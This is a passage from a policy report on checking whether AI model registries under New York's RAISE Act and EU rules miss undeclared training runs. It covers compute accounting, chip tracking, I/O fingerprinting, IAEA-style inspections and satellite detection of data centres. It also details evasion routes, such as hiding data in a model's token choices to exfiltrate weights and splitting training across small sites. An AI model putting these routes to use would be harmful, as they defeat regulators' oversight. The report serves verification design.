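The verifier could also leave some chips out of the accounting by limiting their links to a speed that is fast enough for answering questions but far too slow for large training runs. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange corrections to its weights. For a model with 400 billion parameters, one full set of corrections at two bytes each is 800 gigabytes. Chips that answer questions send out text, which takes a few bytes per token.

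Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. At 40 per cent utilisation, 128 of the chips in the example perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations a year. One group working alone would need about six years to reach the EU's threshold and more than 60 to reach New York's.

If the company put 60,000 of its 100,000 chips into such groups, the verifier would have to balance only the other 40,000, which have a capacity of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year. An undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP would then take up 20 per cent of that capacity instead of 8 per cent, and a run of 10^25 would take up 2 per cent.

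Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods, because it could use existing chips with modified network equipment and wouldn't require access to anyone's code. Inspectors and cameras would check that nobody had added a faster cable. The method is still a proposal, and it would burden honest companies. A link slow enough to prevent training might also be too slow for a service that produces images or video.

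The method also assumes that training and answering questions are separate activities, which is less true than it used to be. In reinforcement learning, a restricted group of chips could generate attempts at a task all day and send them, mostly as text, over its slow link to unrestricted chips that update the model's weights. New York and the EU probably both count the computation used to generate these attempts, so chips that the verifier had excluded could have contributed a good part of a run's total under either law.

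### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

A company that trains an undeclared model usually wants to get the weights or the model's answers out of the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would record hashes of all data that enters or leaves the data centre. The company would keep the data, and the verifier would receive only the hashes. Later, the verifier could pick a hash and require the company to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show which declared job it came from.

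The two sides don't have to trust the same computer. Each would watch the device through passive splitters, pieces of optical fibre that divide a beam of light so both sides see the same signal. The company could then confirm that only hashes reached the verifier, and the verifier could confirm that nobody had altered them. The device would also overwrite unused fields in each packet of data and release packets on a fixed schedule, because a company could otherwise hide messages in those fields or in the timing of the packets.

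Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,600 times as much. They point out that other engineers have built the main components separately at full speed, and they expect a small demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

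The largest known gap is in the model's own answers. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a company could hide a message in those choices. Even if the verifier repeated the computation to check the answers, rounding differences would still let the company hide about 0.1 bits per token. A centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could therefore leak 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip serves customers and every answer carries part of the message. Cankaya and colleagues think that software that always gives identical results could nearly close the gap.

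The device would detect an undeclared run only when the company tried to move the results out of the building, since most training traffic stays inside. That may be too late for a law such as New York's, which can require a company to file once it starts training. The proposal also assumes that data can leave only through the monitored cables, so someone has to watch for radio transmitters and staff carrying disks.

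### Checking chips at random

A verifier that can establish what a single chip has been doing doesn't need to examine them all. If a share p of the chips ran an undeclared job, and the verifier checks n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term in brackets is the chance that one check misses the job, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n checks miss it. If 1 per cent of the chips ran the job, 299 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. At that share, the number of checks needed is practically the same for a fleet of 100,000 chips as for one of 10 million.

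The share depends on the size of the run. The figures in the table are for an assumed 100,000 chips, 40 per cent utilisation and a year-long run.

| Undeclared run | Chips involved | Share of the fleet | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | 7.9% | 37 |
| 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | 0.8% | About 380 |

Few checks are needed. Uncertainty about utilisation makes the balance unreliable, but it affects these checks much less. If the chips were slower than expected, the company would need more of them for the same run, and the checks would be more likely to find one.

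The formula assumes that a check always recognises a chip that took part. If a check does so only half the time, 299 checks give a 78 per cent chance of finding one, and the verifier needs 598 to get back to 95 per cent. If the company has learned to forge the logs so that the checks never work, no number of checks is enough.

The checks also have to be independent. AI chips often sit eight to a server, and a large job normally uses whole servers, so inspecting all eight chips adds little information beyond inspecting one. An inspector who examined 296 chips in 37 servers would have about a 31 per cent chance of finding a job that used 1 per cent of the servers.

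Shavit's version of the formula allows for chips that took part in the run but saved no evidence of it. If a chip saves a copy of its weights once every ten days on average, it has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in 30 days. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations on a fleet of 100,000 chips, he calculates that 60 checks a year would give a 90 per cent chance of detection. A run of about 10^25 operations would require 771. He assumes that the chips work at full speed, so fewer of them take part than in the table above and the verifier has to make more checks.

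His guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold. Weights saved during the first half of such a run are not incriminating, because the company could have stopped there and stayed within the rules. A company that went 10 per cent over the threshold would probably escape detection. A registry with a threshold of 10^26 would therefore need to set its checks for runs of half that size.

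Shavit also estimated that inspectors would have to make about 232,000 checks a year to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a training run of 10^25 operations among 10 million chips worldwide within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate dates from 2023 and is probably too low now, because the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of chips. Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, according to a figure that Baker and colleagues cite.

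The same arithmetic applies to records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a company has misreported 0.1 per cent of its traffic, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of finding an example.

All these calculations assume that the verifier samples from a complete list. If 5,000 chips are missing from the list, the sample cannot include any of them.

### Counting the chips

The best source for the list of chips is the companies that make and sell them, since it has to come from someone other than the companies that use them. Few factories can make chips with features fine enough for advanced AI, and Shavit counted fewer than two dozen in 2023. He proposed that a group of governments monitor these factories, follow the chips through packaging and assembly, and record the final owner of each one under its serial number. Owners would report when they sold a chip or when one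 broke. If chips disappeared on the way, whoever last had them would be responsible.

No such directory exists. Until one does, a regulator could use sales records to trace chips from the manufacturer through distributors and server makers to the data centres. This gives a second balance, in chips instead of operations. Suppose the records show that 100,000 chips entered a country. Data centres declare 92,000, dealers have 3,000 in stock, and 1,000 have broken. The remaining 4,000 could perform about 5 × 10^25 operations a year at 40 per cent utilisation. That is five times the EU's threshold, and in two years the chips could reach New York's.

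Sales records have several gaps. A company that designs chips for its own use, as Google does, may never sell them, so the figures have to come from the factory. The records may end at a reseller, or at a subsidiary the regulator doesn't recognize. And many chips were sold before anyone thought of tracking them. Baker and colleagues think investigators could trace many of these chips afterwards, though not easily.

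Diversion, in which chips end up with someone other than the recorded buyer, distorts the accounts of both parties. Suppose records show that a company has 100,000 chips, but it has quietly resold 5,000. About 5 per cent of its recorded capacity will be unexplained, and the verifier may waste months looking for a training run that never happened. Meanwhile, the new owner can use the 5,000 chips to perform another 6.3 × 10^25 operations a year while its declared uses still match its recorded capacity.

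The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, shows how hard it can be to account for chips from records. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that American officials were investigating whether the company had helped Chinese firms get around export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion. The allegations concern the supply of chips and are not evidence of an undeclared training run.

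A physical count is the most direct remedy. Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, compare serial numbers with the sales records, and install cameras to detect any later removal of chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that inspectors could be ready to verify chip counts in less than a year. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because the supply chain is narrow and distributed training lets many small sites do the work of a large one.

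Chips could also report their own location. Servers around the world would send each chip a signal and time the reply, which sets a maximum distance between the chip and each server. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in two to four years. The method would give only a rough position, and it would fail if the owner extracted the secret key the chip uses to prove its identity, because another machine could then answer in its place.

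Counting the chips at declared sites can show that 4,000 are missing, but not where they are. They may have been scrapped without a record, or they may be running in a data centre the verifier doesn't know about.

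## Searching for undeclared data centres

If sales records show that 4,000 AI chips entered a country and no declared data centre has them, a verifier can look for the building that houses them. A regulator in New York or the EU would have no list of declared data centres to check its findings against, so it would have to ask the operator of each large site who uses the chips. An international agreement would probably require governments to declare their sites, and inspectors would then search for undeclared ones, as nuclear inspectors have done for more than thirty years.

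### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Before 1991 its inspectors mainly checked material that governments had declared. After the Gulf War that year, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to disclose its nuclear programme and gave inspectors much wider access. The inspectors found nuclear activities at thirty sites, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Iraq had declared only one of them, al-Tuwaitha, as containing nuclear material.

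The other 29 sites may not have been omissions in the sense used here, because the rules of the time covered nuclear material. Iraq might not have had to declare a workshop that built equipment for enriching uranium but held no uranium. Iraq's list was incomplete, and the rules also left out much of what inspectors needed to know.

Iraq's declarations were also unreliable after its defeat in the Gulf War. In an IAEA record from 1991, Britain's representative called the first two declarations after the war "seriously deficient" and accused Iraq of a campaign to mislead the agency. The agency had to send people who could recognise a weapons programme. According to an article in the IAEA's bulletin, the first team had 35 members, and governments lent experts in enrichment and weapons technology.

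The lasting response was the Additional Protocol, which a country adds to its basic safeguards agreement. It entitles inspectors to more information and lets them visit more places, including some where the country has declared no nuclear material. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in June 2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol in force.

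### How the IAEA concludes that nothing is hidden

In a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA tries to detect diversion of declared nuclear material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities elsewhere. The rough AI equivalents are chips that leave a declared data centre, undeclared workloads on known chips, and undeclared data centres.

The agency's yearly conclusion about a country depends on how much of this it has been able to check. If it has found no sign of diversion but has not finished looking for undeclared activities, it concludes only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If it has finished looking and found no sign of diversion or undeclared activities, it concludes that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Only a country with an Additional Protocol can get this second conclusion, known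 as the broader conclusion.

According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the agency draws a conclusion about a country only after it has carried out enough inspections and other checks, evaluated everything it knows about the country, followed up every anomaly, and found nothing it considers a concern. A group of specialists for each country writes an evaluation, an internal committee reviews it, and the Director General reports the result to the agency's board.

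The broader conclusion is thus a judgement that a thorough search found nothing. The IAEA offers "credible assurance" rather than proof, because absolute assurance is impossible. It was similarly careful about Iraq, reporting in 1997, after six years of inspections, that there were "no indications" that Iraq could still produce significant amounts of weapon-usable material. It repeated this finding in 2003.

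The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). It was still evaluating another 63 states that had both agreements in force, so 54 per cent of the eligible states had the conclusion. An IAEA summary shows that the total for 2024 was also 75, including Morocco for the first time.

The agency can withhold the broader conclusion because inspectors lacked access, even if it doesn't suspect the country of anything. Ukraine did not get the conclusion for 2025 because the war kept inspectors away from some declared material, though the agency found no sign of a weapons concern there. In Iran, the government would not cooperate, so the agency could not draw any conclusion about material at several declared sites.

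The IAEA is also much more precise about declared sites than undeclared ones. For declared sites, it plans inspections to have a 90, 50 or 20 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, depending on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection. It can calculate these chances because it knows how much material should be at each site and how many items its inspectors will measure. For undeclared activities, the 2014 document calls only for describing the necessary effort "in more general terms".

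The agency has since made this part of its work more systematic. Outside experts helped it define a model of an undeclared nuclear facility, including the equipment, knowledge and industry a country would need to build one. For each country, the agency now works out the routes to a weapon, estimates how long each would take, and sets targets for detecting the steps along the way, including undeclared ones. It gives more attention to routes that would take two years or less than to those that would take five. A verifier of AI agreements could start the same way, by listing what a hidden data centre would need and identifying which of those things would leave a trace.

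This work takes a large, permanent organisation. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Establishing what happened at an undeclared site can still take decades. In June 2025 the IAEA's Director General reported that three undeclared locations in Iran had belonged to a nuclear programme that ended in the early 2000s.

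### What a data centre looks like from outside

Nearly all the electricity that a data centre uses turns into heat, which its operator has to remove. This makes large AI data centres conspicuous. Epoch AI, which tracks them with satellite images and public documents, looks for a combination of three features that warehouses and factories don't usually share:

- rows of cooling units with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof;
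- backup generators, usually diesel, lined up along the building;
- an electrical substation nearby.

The search usually begins with a rumour or a news story. Epoch AI's staff learned from The New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, and then read that some were in Madison County. They looked through images of the county for freshly cleared land, found some likely buildings, and compared them with an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. Searchers also find some data centres by chance. While looking for part of a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park, the staff came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

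Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent and, though coarse, detailed enough to show when builders clear land and put up walls. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Infrared images show heat, which helps show whether a finished site is running, and Epoch AI sometimes uses ones taken by drones. Civilian satellites record heat in less detail. The thermal sensors on the American Landsat satellites, for example, have pixels about 100 metres across, so a small data centre would be hard to distinguish from its neighbours.

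The fans also give an idea of how much computing is inside:

power of the computers = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI estimates the power of a data centre's computers from the capacity of its cooling equipment, allowing for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit gave the flow of cooling water, which works out at about 212 megawatts. The method isn't always so accurate. Epoch AI thinks that about 80 per cent of its estimates of computer power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts for one building, far too much for its size.

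**Permits and power.** American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators. The application gives the number and capacity of the generators, and may include the owner's name, the address and a site plan. Backup capacity often roughly equals the site's peak demand, though less often at the largest sites. Grid operators also publish some information about large new customers. But local governments differ in what they put online, and permits describe plans that may change.

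A regulator with legal powers could go further than Epoch AI and ask electricity companies for a list of customers above a certain size. This may work better than photographs, because a data centre with no visible fans still has an electricity meter. The list would include factories and cryptocurrency miners, which the regulator would have to rule out. A site that generates its own power could be missing from the list, but if it used gas turbines, it would need an air-quality permit, which the regulator could check for.

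**Suppliers and contractors.** A data centre's owner has to buy transformers, switchgear, generators and cooling units, and hire a builder. Those companies keep records and sometimes talk about their work. One of Epoch AI's sources on Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is Mortenson, a construction company that discussed its part in the project. The IAEA similarly uses trade information to look for undeclared nuclear work. If a company with no known AI business ordered liquid cooling and fast network switches, it would be worth asking why.

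These signals are strong evidence against a company but weaker against a government. A company that wants to hide a data centre doesn't control the electricity supplier, the permit office or the satellites overhead. A government may control the first two, and it can build underground or inside an existing industrial site. This may be why Baker and colleagues, who examine the case of a government determined to cheat, treat satellite images and public information only as supplements to stronger methods. They put more weight on whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies, but say it is unclear how effective any of the three would be. The usefulness of interviews, for example, depends on how well staff can lie.

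### How much Epoch AI has found

Epoch AI's database began with 13 of the largest data centres in the United States. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December the estimate was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The method also works outside the United States. In November Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

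The coverage figure is a rare estimate of how much a list is missing. The list's compilers could make it because a separate database of chip sales gave them the capacity of all the chips manufacturers have sold, which they compared with the capacity of the sites they have found. The wide interval shows how uncertain that comparison still is.

Epoch AI will have missed many data centres whose owners never tried to hide them, because it concentrates on the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and has only recently begun to expand outside the United States. The 54 per cent figure is therefore not the share of the world's AI computing that is in hidden buildings.

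Small data centres account for some of the gap, and Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Amazon's standard data centre is also harder to spot because it has no obvious fans outside, yet it can contain tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

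A regulator that wanted to repeat the work would also need people who can read the images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read them. SemiAnalysis, a research company, sells its own model based on satellite images to businesses rather than publishing it.

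### How large a site a training run needs

An Nvidia H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent of that speed, it performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so completing a training run of 10^26 operations in that time takes about 29,000 chips. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for networking and other equipment, making about 1.45 kilowatts per chip and 42 megawatts for the run. With cooling and other losses, the site would need between 50 and 59 megawatts from the grid.

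Newer chips do the same work with less power. Nvidia's B200, the generation after the H100, draws about 1.2 kilowatts in the company's 72-chip racks. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to cover the rest of the equipment, giving 2.1 kilowatts. But the B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100. Epoch AI believes that most leading developers now train with 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the top speed of both chips. The table assumes 40 per cent utilisation throughout, although developers may not reach that with 8-bit arithmetic.

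| Chip and arithmetic | Chips for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | Power for 10^26 | Power for 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 29,000 | 42 MW | 4.2 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 14,600 | 21 MW | 2.1 MW |
| B200, 16-bit | 11,600 | 24 MW | 2.4 MW |
| B200, 8-bit | 5,800 | 12 MW | 1.2 MW |

Every site in the table is well below 100 megawatts, in the range where Epoch AI expects to miss many data centres. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 would need only about 580 of the newer chips, or eight racks. These would fit in one room of an ordinary data centre, and the building would not look unusual. A company willing to let the run take 200 days would need only four racks.

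Satellites are more useful for runs far above the thresholds. A run of 10^27 operations in 100 days would need between 120 and 240 megawatts on B200 chips. Few companies have a site of that size, and most of them are well known. Satellite searches therefore work best for the developers least likely to be missing from New York's list.

Undeclared data centres are likely to become harder to find. Epoch AI finds that the power of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. As more very large sites appear, a 40-megawatt site stands out less. Each new generation of chips also reduces the power needed for a training run of a given size.

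### Visiting a suspect site

Images and permits can show that a building is probably a data centre, but somebody normally has to ask or go inside to find out what is in it. The IAEA begins by asking. For example, its 2014 document says it would ask a country to explain a satellite image that shows buildings missing from the country's own map of a site, or a scientific article about work with nuclear material that the country has not reported. If the explanation isn't good enough, the Additional Protocol allows the agency to send inspectors.

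Inspectors at a data centre could see whether the machines contain AI chips and, if so, count them as they would at a declared site. They could also ask for the contracts of customers who rent space there. These checks would quickly clear a cryptocurrency mine or a bank's computer centre. If the chips belonged to an unknown company, the regulator could then look up its name in the registry.

Work with uranium or plutonium leaves tiny particles behind, and the IAEA samples surfaces partly to find signs of undeclared material. Computation leaves no comparable trace for AI inspectors to find. If the operator has removed the chips, inspectors may still find the cooling pipes and power supply, which would show how much computing the site could have supported but not what anyone had trained there. The amount of notice inspectors have to give therefore matters a good deal, because an operator with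 enough warning could remove the chips before they arrive.

Finding a data centre may not reveal much about a particular training run. Epoch AI often cannot tell who uses a data centre, or how much of it they use, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from Oracle, Amazon and others on terms that are often secret. To find out what the chips had been used for, the verifier would still need the records and tests used to account for known chips.

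### What finding nothing proves

A search that finds nothing is evidence that nothing is there, but how strong it is depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let p be the probability of a hidden site before the search, and d the detection probability, meaning the chance that the search finds the site if it exists. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a hidden site falls to

p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

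If 100 of 1,000 countries each have a hidden site, p is 10 per cent. A search with a detection probability of 80 per cent finds 80 of the sites and misses 20. It reports nothing for the 20 countries whose sites it missed and the 900 that have none. The probability that one of these 920 countries has a hidden site is 20 in 920, or about 2 per cent. With a detection probability of 30 per cent, the search misses 70 sites, and the probability is 70 in 970, or about 7 per cent.

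| Probability before the search | After a search with d = 80% | After a search with d = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 2% | 7% |
| 50% | 17% | 41% |

When inspectors report finding no undeclared data centres, two people can reasonably disagree about whether any exist if one suspected the country beforehand and the other did not. Inspectors who visit only declared sites have almost no chance of finding an undeclared one, so their report leaves a 10 per cent suspicion at about 10 per cent. Inspectors in Iraq were in roughly this position before 1991.

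Repeating a weak search helps only if the new search can find what the old one missed. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an undeclared data centre exists. Five independent searches, each with a 30 per cent chance of detecting it, would lower that figure to about 2 per cent if they all found nothing. Five rounds of satellite images would lower it much less, since a data centre with no visible fans would be missed every time. Checking electricity customers and then interviewing builders would be a better way to follow up the first images.

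The detection probability also depends on the size of the site. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a country is hiding a large site and a 5 per cent chance that it is hiding a small one, but not both. The search would find a large site 80 per cent of the time and a small one 5 per cent of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance of a large site falls to about 1 per cent, but the chance of a small one stays at about 5 per cent. An inspectorate could then say with some confidence that the country had no hidden gigawatt data centre, but it would have learned almost nothing about whether there was a hidden site with eight racks.

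The figures of 80 and 30 per cent are assumptions. Epoch AI's coverage estimate is one of the few published numbers close to a detection probability, and its interval of 30 to 79 per cent happens to be almost the same as the range used here. But it measures the share of computing capacity in the database, not the chance of finding a given site. As a detection probability, it may be too low, because Epoch AI doesn't try to find every data centre, or too high, because most owners of the sites it found weren't hiding them.

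A regulator could test how reliably image analysts find ordinary data centres. It could get a list of data centres from electricity companies, keep it from the analysts, and see what share of the sites they find. If they found 18 of 30, their detection probability for ordinary sites would be about 60 per cent. It would presumably be lower for sites whose owners had tried to conceal them.

### Training spread over several sites

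Developers can also train one model in several places at once. This is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange data, and links between cities are much slower than those inside a building. Companies with their own fibre networks have managed it for years. Google stated in its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models that it had trained the largest one across multiple data centres.

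Training over ordinary internet connections is harder, and the public examples are smaller. In November 2024 Prime Intellect, an American start-up, released INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on about a trillion tokens using computers on three continents. By the usual formula, this took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. It showed that the method works, but not that anyone could use it secretly to train a model a thousand times larger. The techniques have had two years to improve, so this result may not reflect the current limit.

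Scher and Thiergart expect that developers will keep training large models in a few big data centres as long as nobody forbids it. But under an international ban, a government that wanted to cheat might spread the work over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. They conclude that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

On H100 chips, a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would take six such sites, each using about 7 megawatts. Splitting the run makes each site less visible, but it also gives searchers six chances instead of one. If they would have found a single large site 80 per cent of the time, the split reduces their chance of finding anything only if they would find each small site less than 24 per cent of the time:

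1 − (1 − 0.24)^6 ≈ 0.8

If searchers had a 5 per cent chance of finding each small site, they would find at least one of the six only 26 per cent of the time. Even then, they might see only a modest data centre with no sign that it had been part of something larger. The calculation treats the six sites as independent. In practice, one builder or employee might know about several of them, which would help the searchers, or all six might have the same design and be missed for the same reason.

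A developer could rent space for its chips in several commercial data centres that operate openly. A search for undeclared buildings would not find these chips. The verifier would have to ask the landlords who their tenants are, or trace the chips from the companies that sold them.

A company that only wanted to stay off New York's registry would have little reason to run six sites in place of one. Registration doesn't limit what a developer may train, and the extra sites would probably cost far more than the $1,000 a day that New York can charge for not filing. A government breaking a treaty, or a company using chips it wasn't allowed to buy, would have much stronger reasons to split up its computing this way.

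## Designing registration so that omissions can be found

A registration duty exposes companies that avoid it only if somebody knows that they should have registered. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, expected such companies to attract attention because scrupulous companies would register. The wording of the law affects how easily anyone can identify a company that should have registered, because it determines what an entry contains, when a company has to file, and whether the regulator can demand an answer from a company that hasn't filed.

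### Registering runs as well as developers

A registry of runs would list each training run above the threshold, with its start date, expected compute, chip supplier and, later, its outcome. The regulator could compare these entries with cloud bills, chip counts and electricity records, and could then find that a registered company had left out one of its three runs. Under New York's present rules, the missing run would not count as an omission, because the registry is a list of companies and this company is already on it.

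New York might not need a new statute to require an inventory of training runs. The New York State Legislature provided that the disclosure statement "shall contain all the information required by the office", and separately allowed the office to consider further reporting requirements that help safety and transparency. A developer could object that the legislature listed owners, addresses and contacts and did not mean to authorise such an inventory, but an amendment would settle that question.

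The extra paperwork would be small, since few companies do more than a handful of runs above 10^26 operations a year. The main objection is that the size and date of a run reveal a developer's plans.

The law could also use a threshold that outsiders can measure. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring registration of any model that passes one of several thresholds, including 10^26 operations, 10^14 tokens of training data, and 10^12 active parameters (those the model uses for each token). Anyone who downloads an open model can count its parameters, so they could show that a model above the parameter threshold was missing from the registry without having to establish its compute. However, this threshold would also cover some lightly trained models. A model with 10^12 active parameters trained on only 10^12 tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations,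 which is below even the EU's compute threshold.

### An identifier for each developer and model

A registry could give each developer and each model a number that stays the same when a company changes its name or sells the model. American medical devices already carry such identifiers. If cloud companies and customers recorded the number, a checker could match records without having to know that Google DeepMind, Google and Alphabet belong together. In the earlier capture–recapture example, two missed matches raised the estimated total from 30 models to 36.

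The law has to define what each registration number identifies. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group similar models into a family and file a full entry only for a version that exceeds the earlier ones by, for example, 20 per cent in size, compute or training data. Developers would report only the names of other versions. Because this tempts developers to put everything into one family, McKernon and colleagues would make every member meet the strictest requirement that applies to any of them. Alternatively, each large pre-training run could have one number, with a suffix for each later version. That would fit the European Commission's rule that versions from the same run are one model, and outsiders could see which versions an entry covers.

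### Filing before training

Drug companies register a new drug with the American authorities before clinical trials, and pesticide makers register before manufacture. McKernon and colleagues mention both precedents but recommend that AI developers register later, before public deployment. Their reasons are that a developer can't report a model's abilities or final compute before training it, and that many models never reach the public. But they accept that a model can cause harm before its release, and that governments should eventually learn about models during development.

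Early filing also helps anyone checking completeness, because it creates a dated entry before the developer knows whether the run will succeed. Runs that fail or stay inside the company therefore still leave a record.

A law could require developers to file a short notice before training, with their name, the start date and the planned compute, and a full entry before release. They would later have to explain what became of each run. If a regulator received 40 notices in a year and 25 led to released models, it could ask about the other 15. One drawback is that developers would have to file notices even for runs they later postpone or cancel. The EU's two-week rule already comes close to this for models that a provider intends to put on the European market.

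### Companies that have not filed

When a company is missing from a registry, outsiders usually can't tell whether it is exempt, late or hiding something. The regulator could ask every unregistered company that might plausibly be covered for a signed statement that it is not. In the statement, the company would give the training compute of its largest model, explain how it made the estimate, and name a senior person responsible for the answer.

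Suppose New York's office, DIGIT, writes to 60 companies that have bought or rented large numbers of AI chips. Fifteen are already on the list and 35 sign the statement. Four discover they should have filed and do so, and six don't reply. DIGIT now has six companies to investigate first instead of 45, and 35 written estimates to compare with any evidence that turns up later. A developer concealing a run could sign a false statement, but it could no longer claim to have misunderstood the law.

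At present DIGIT would have to rely on goodwill, because the RAISE Act doesn't expressly oblige a company outside its scope to answer such a letter. The Act punishes false information in a disclosure statement and misleading statements by frontier developers about catastrophic risk. But a company that falsely denied being a frontier developer would have submitted no disclosure statement, and a compute figure is not obviously a statement about catastrophic risk. Other state laws against false statements might apply, but it would be better for the Act to prohibit false answers explicitly.

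The main objection to these letters is that they make work for companies that have no duty to register. One letter a year to a few dozen large companies is a modest demand, but writing to every business that adapts an open model would impose a much larger burden. The regulator therefore needs a sensible rule for choosing which companies to write to, such as the number of chips a company controls.

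The European Commission can already demand information from providers and designate a model that a provider should have notified it about. These powers matter most when a company argues that it isn't covered, because the regulator can add the model to the registry and leave the company to contest the decision. The regulator may be wrong, so the company needs notice, a chance to reply and a right of appeal, which take staff and time.

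A regulator with this power should also mark the entries it adds itself. If it had added three of the 20 models on its list, readers would know that developers had declared at most 85 per cent of the models that should be on it.

### Exchanging lists between jurisdictions

New York has to publish its list, so authorities elsewhere can use it without an agreement. DIGIT can't use EU notifications unless the Commission shares them. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT pass incident reports and risk summaries to other governmental bodies but doesn't mention disclosure statements, so exchanging anything beyond the published names would also need a clearer legal basis.

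DIGIT may soon have another US source to check its list against. The Paypers reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027, with requirements similar to California's plus independent safety audits. If an Illinois auditor reported on a large developer missing from New York's list, DIGIT would have a good reason to contact the developer.

Different thresholds would produce some false alarms, since a model can be above the EU's threshold but below New York's. Confidentiality is a more serious objection, since a list is more likely to leak when more authorities receive it.

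McKernon and colleagues suggest that countries could recognise each other's registrations, so that a developer files only once. This would save work but remove a way to find omissions. When a developer has to file in two countries and files in only one, someone can notice the discrepancy between the registries. Countries could keep this check by agreeing on one form and still requiring developers to file a separate copy with each authority.

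### Publishing an estimate of coverage

A regulator could report each year how many candidates it considered, how many were registered, how many filed only after receiving a letter, and how many cases remained open. It could then give a range for the coverage rate and explain the assumptions behind it.

In New York, DIGIT could include an estimate of the registry's completeness in its annual report without new legislation. The report, required from 1 January 2028, must contain any information DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and any changes to the law that it recommends.

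Companies that want to stay hidden might learn from such an estimate how weak the search is. In a small industry, even saying that one case remains open could point to a particular company. DIGIT could deal with both problems by leaving out its methods for finding concealed runs and waiting to publish until it has closed the sensitive cases.

A regulator also has an interest in reporting a high figure. New York City, for example, found far fewer problems under its hiring law than the state's auditors did at the same employers. An outside body should therefore compile the list of candidates or check it. The state's new AI research centre at Binghamton University could do this, as it is already due to work with DIGIT on developers' safety frameworks.

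### Refusing service to unregistered models

Hadfield and colleagues proposed a stronger inducement to register than a fine. They would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. Customers would then ask for proof of registration, and a developer without it would lose sales. Neither New York nor the EU adopted this idea.

McKernon and colleagues compare the customers' duty to the rules that make banks verify their clients, pharmacies check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner, and employers check that workers have the legal right to work. In their proposal, the registry would have a public search page, and registered developers would receive a digital certificate like the one behind the padlock in a web browser. Businesses that used an unregistered model would face fines that rose with the scale of use. The duty could start six to 12 months after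 the registry opened, to give customers time to learn about it.

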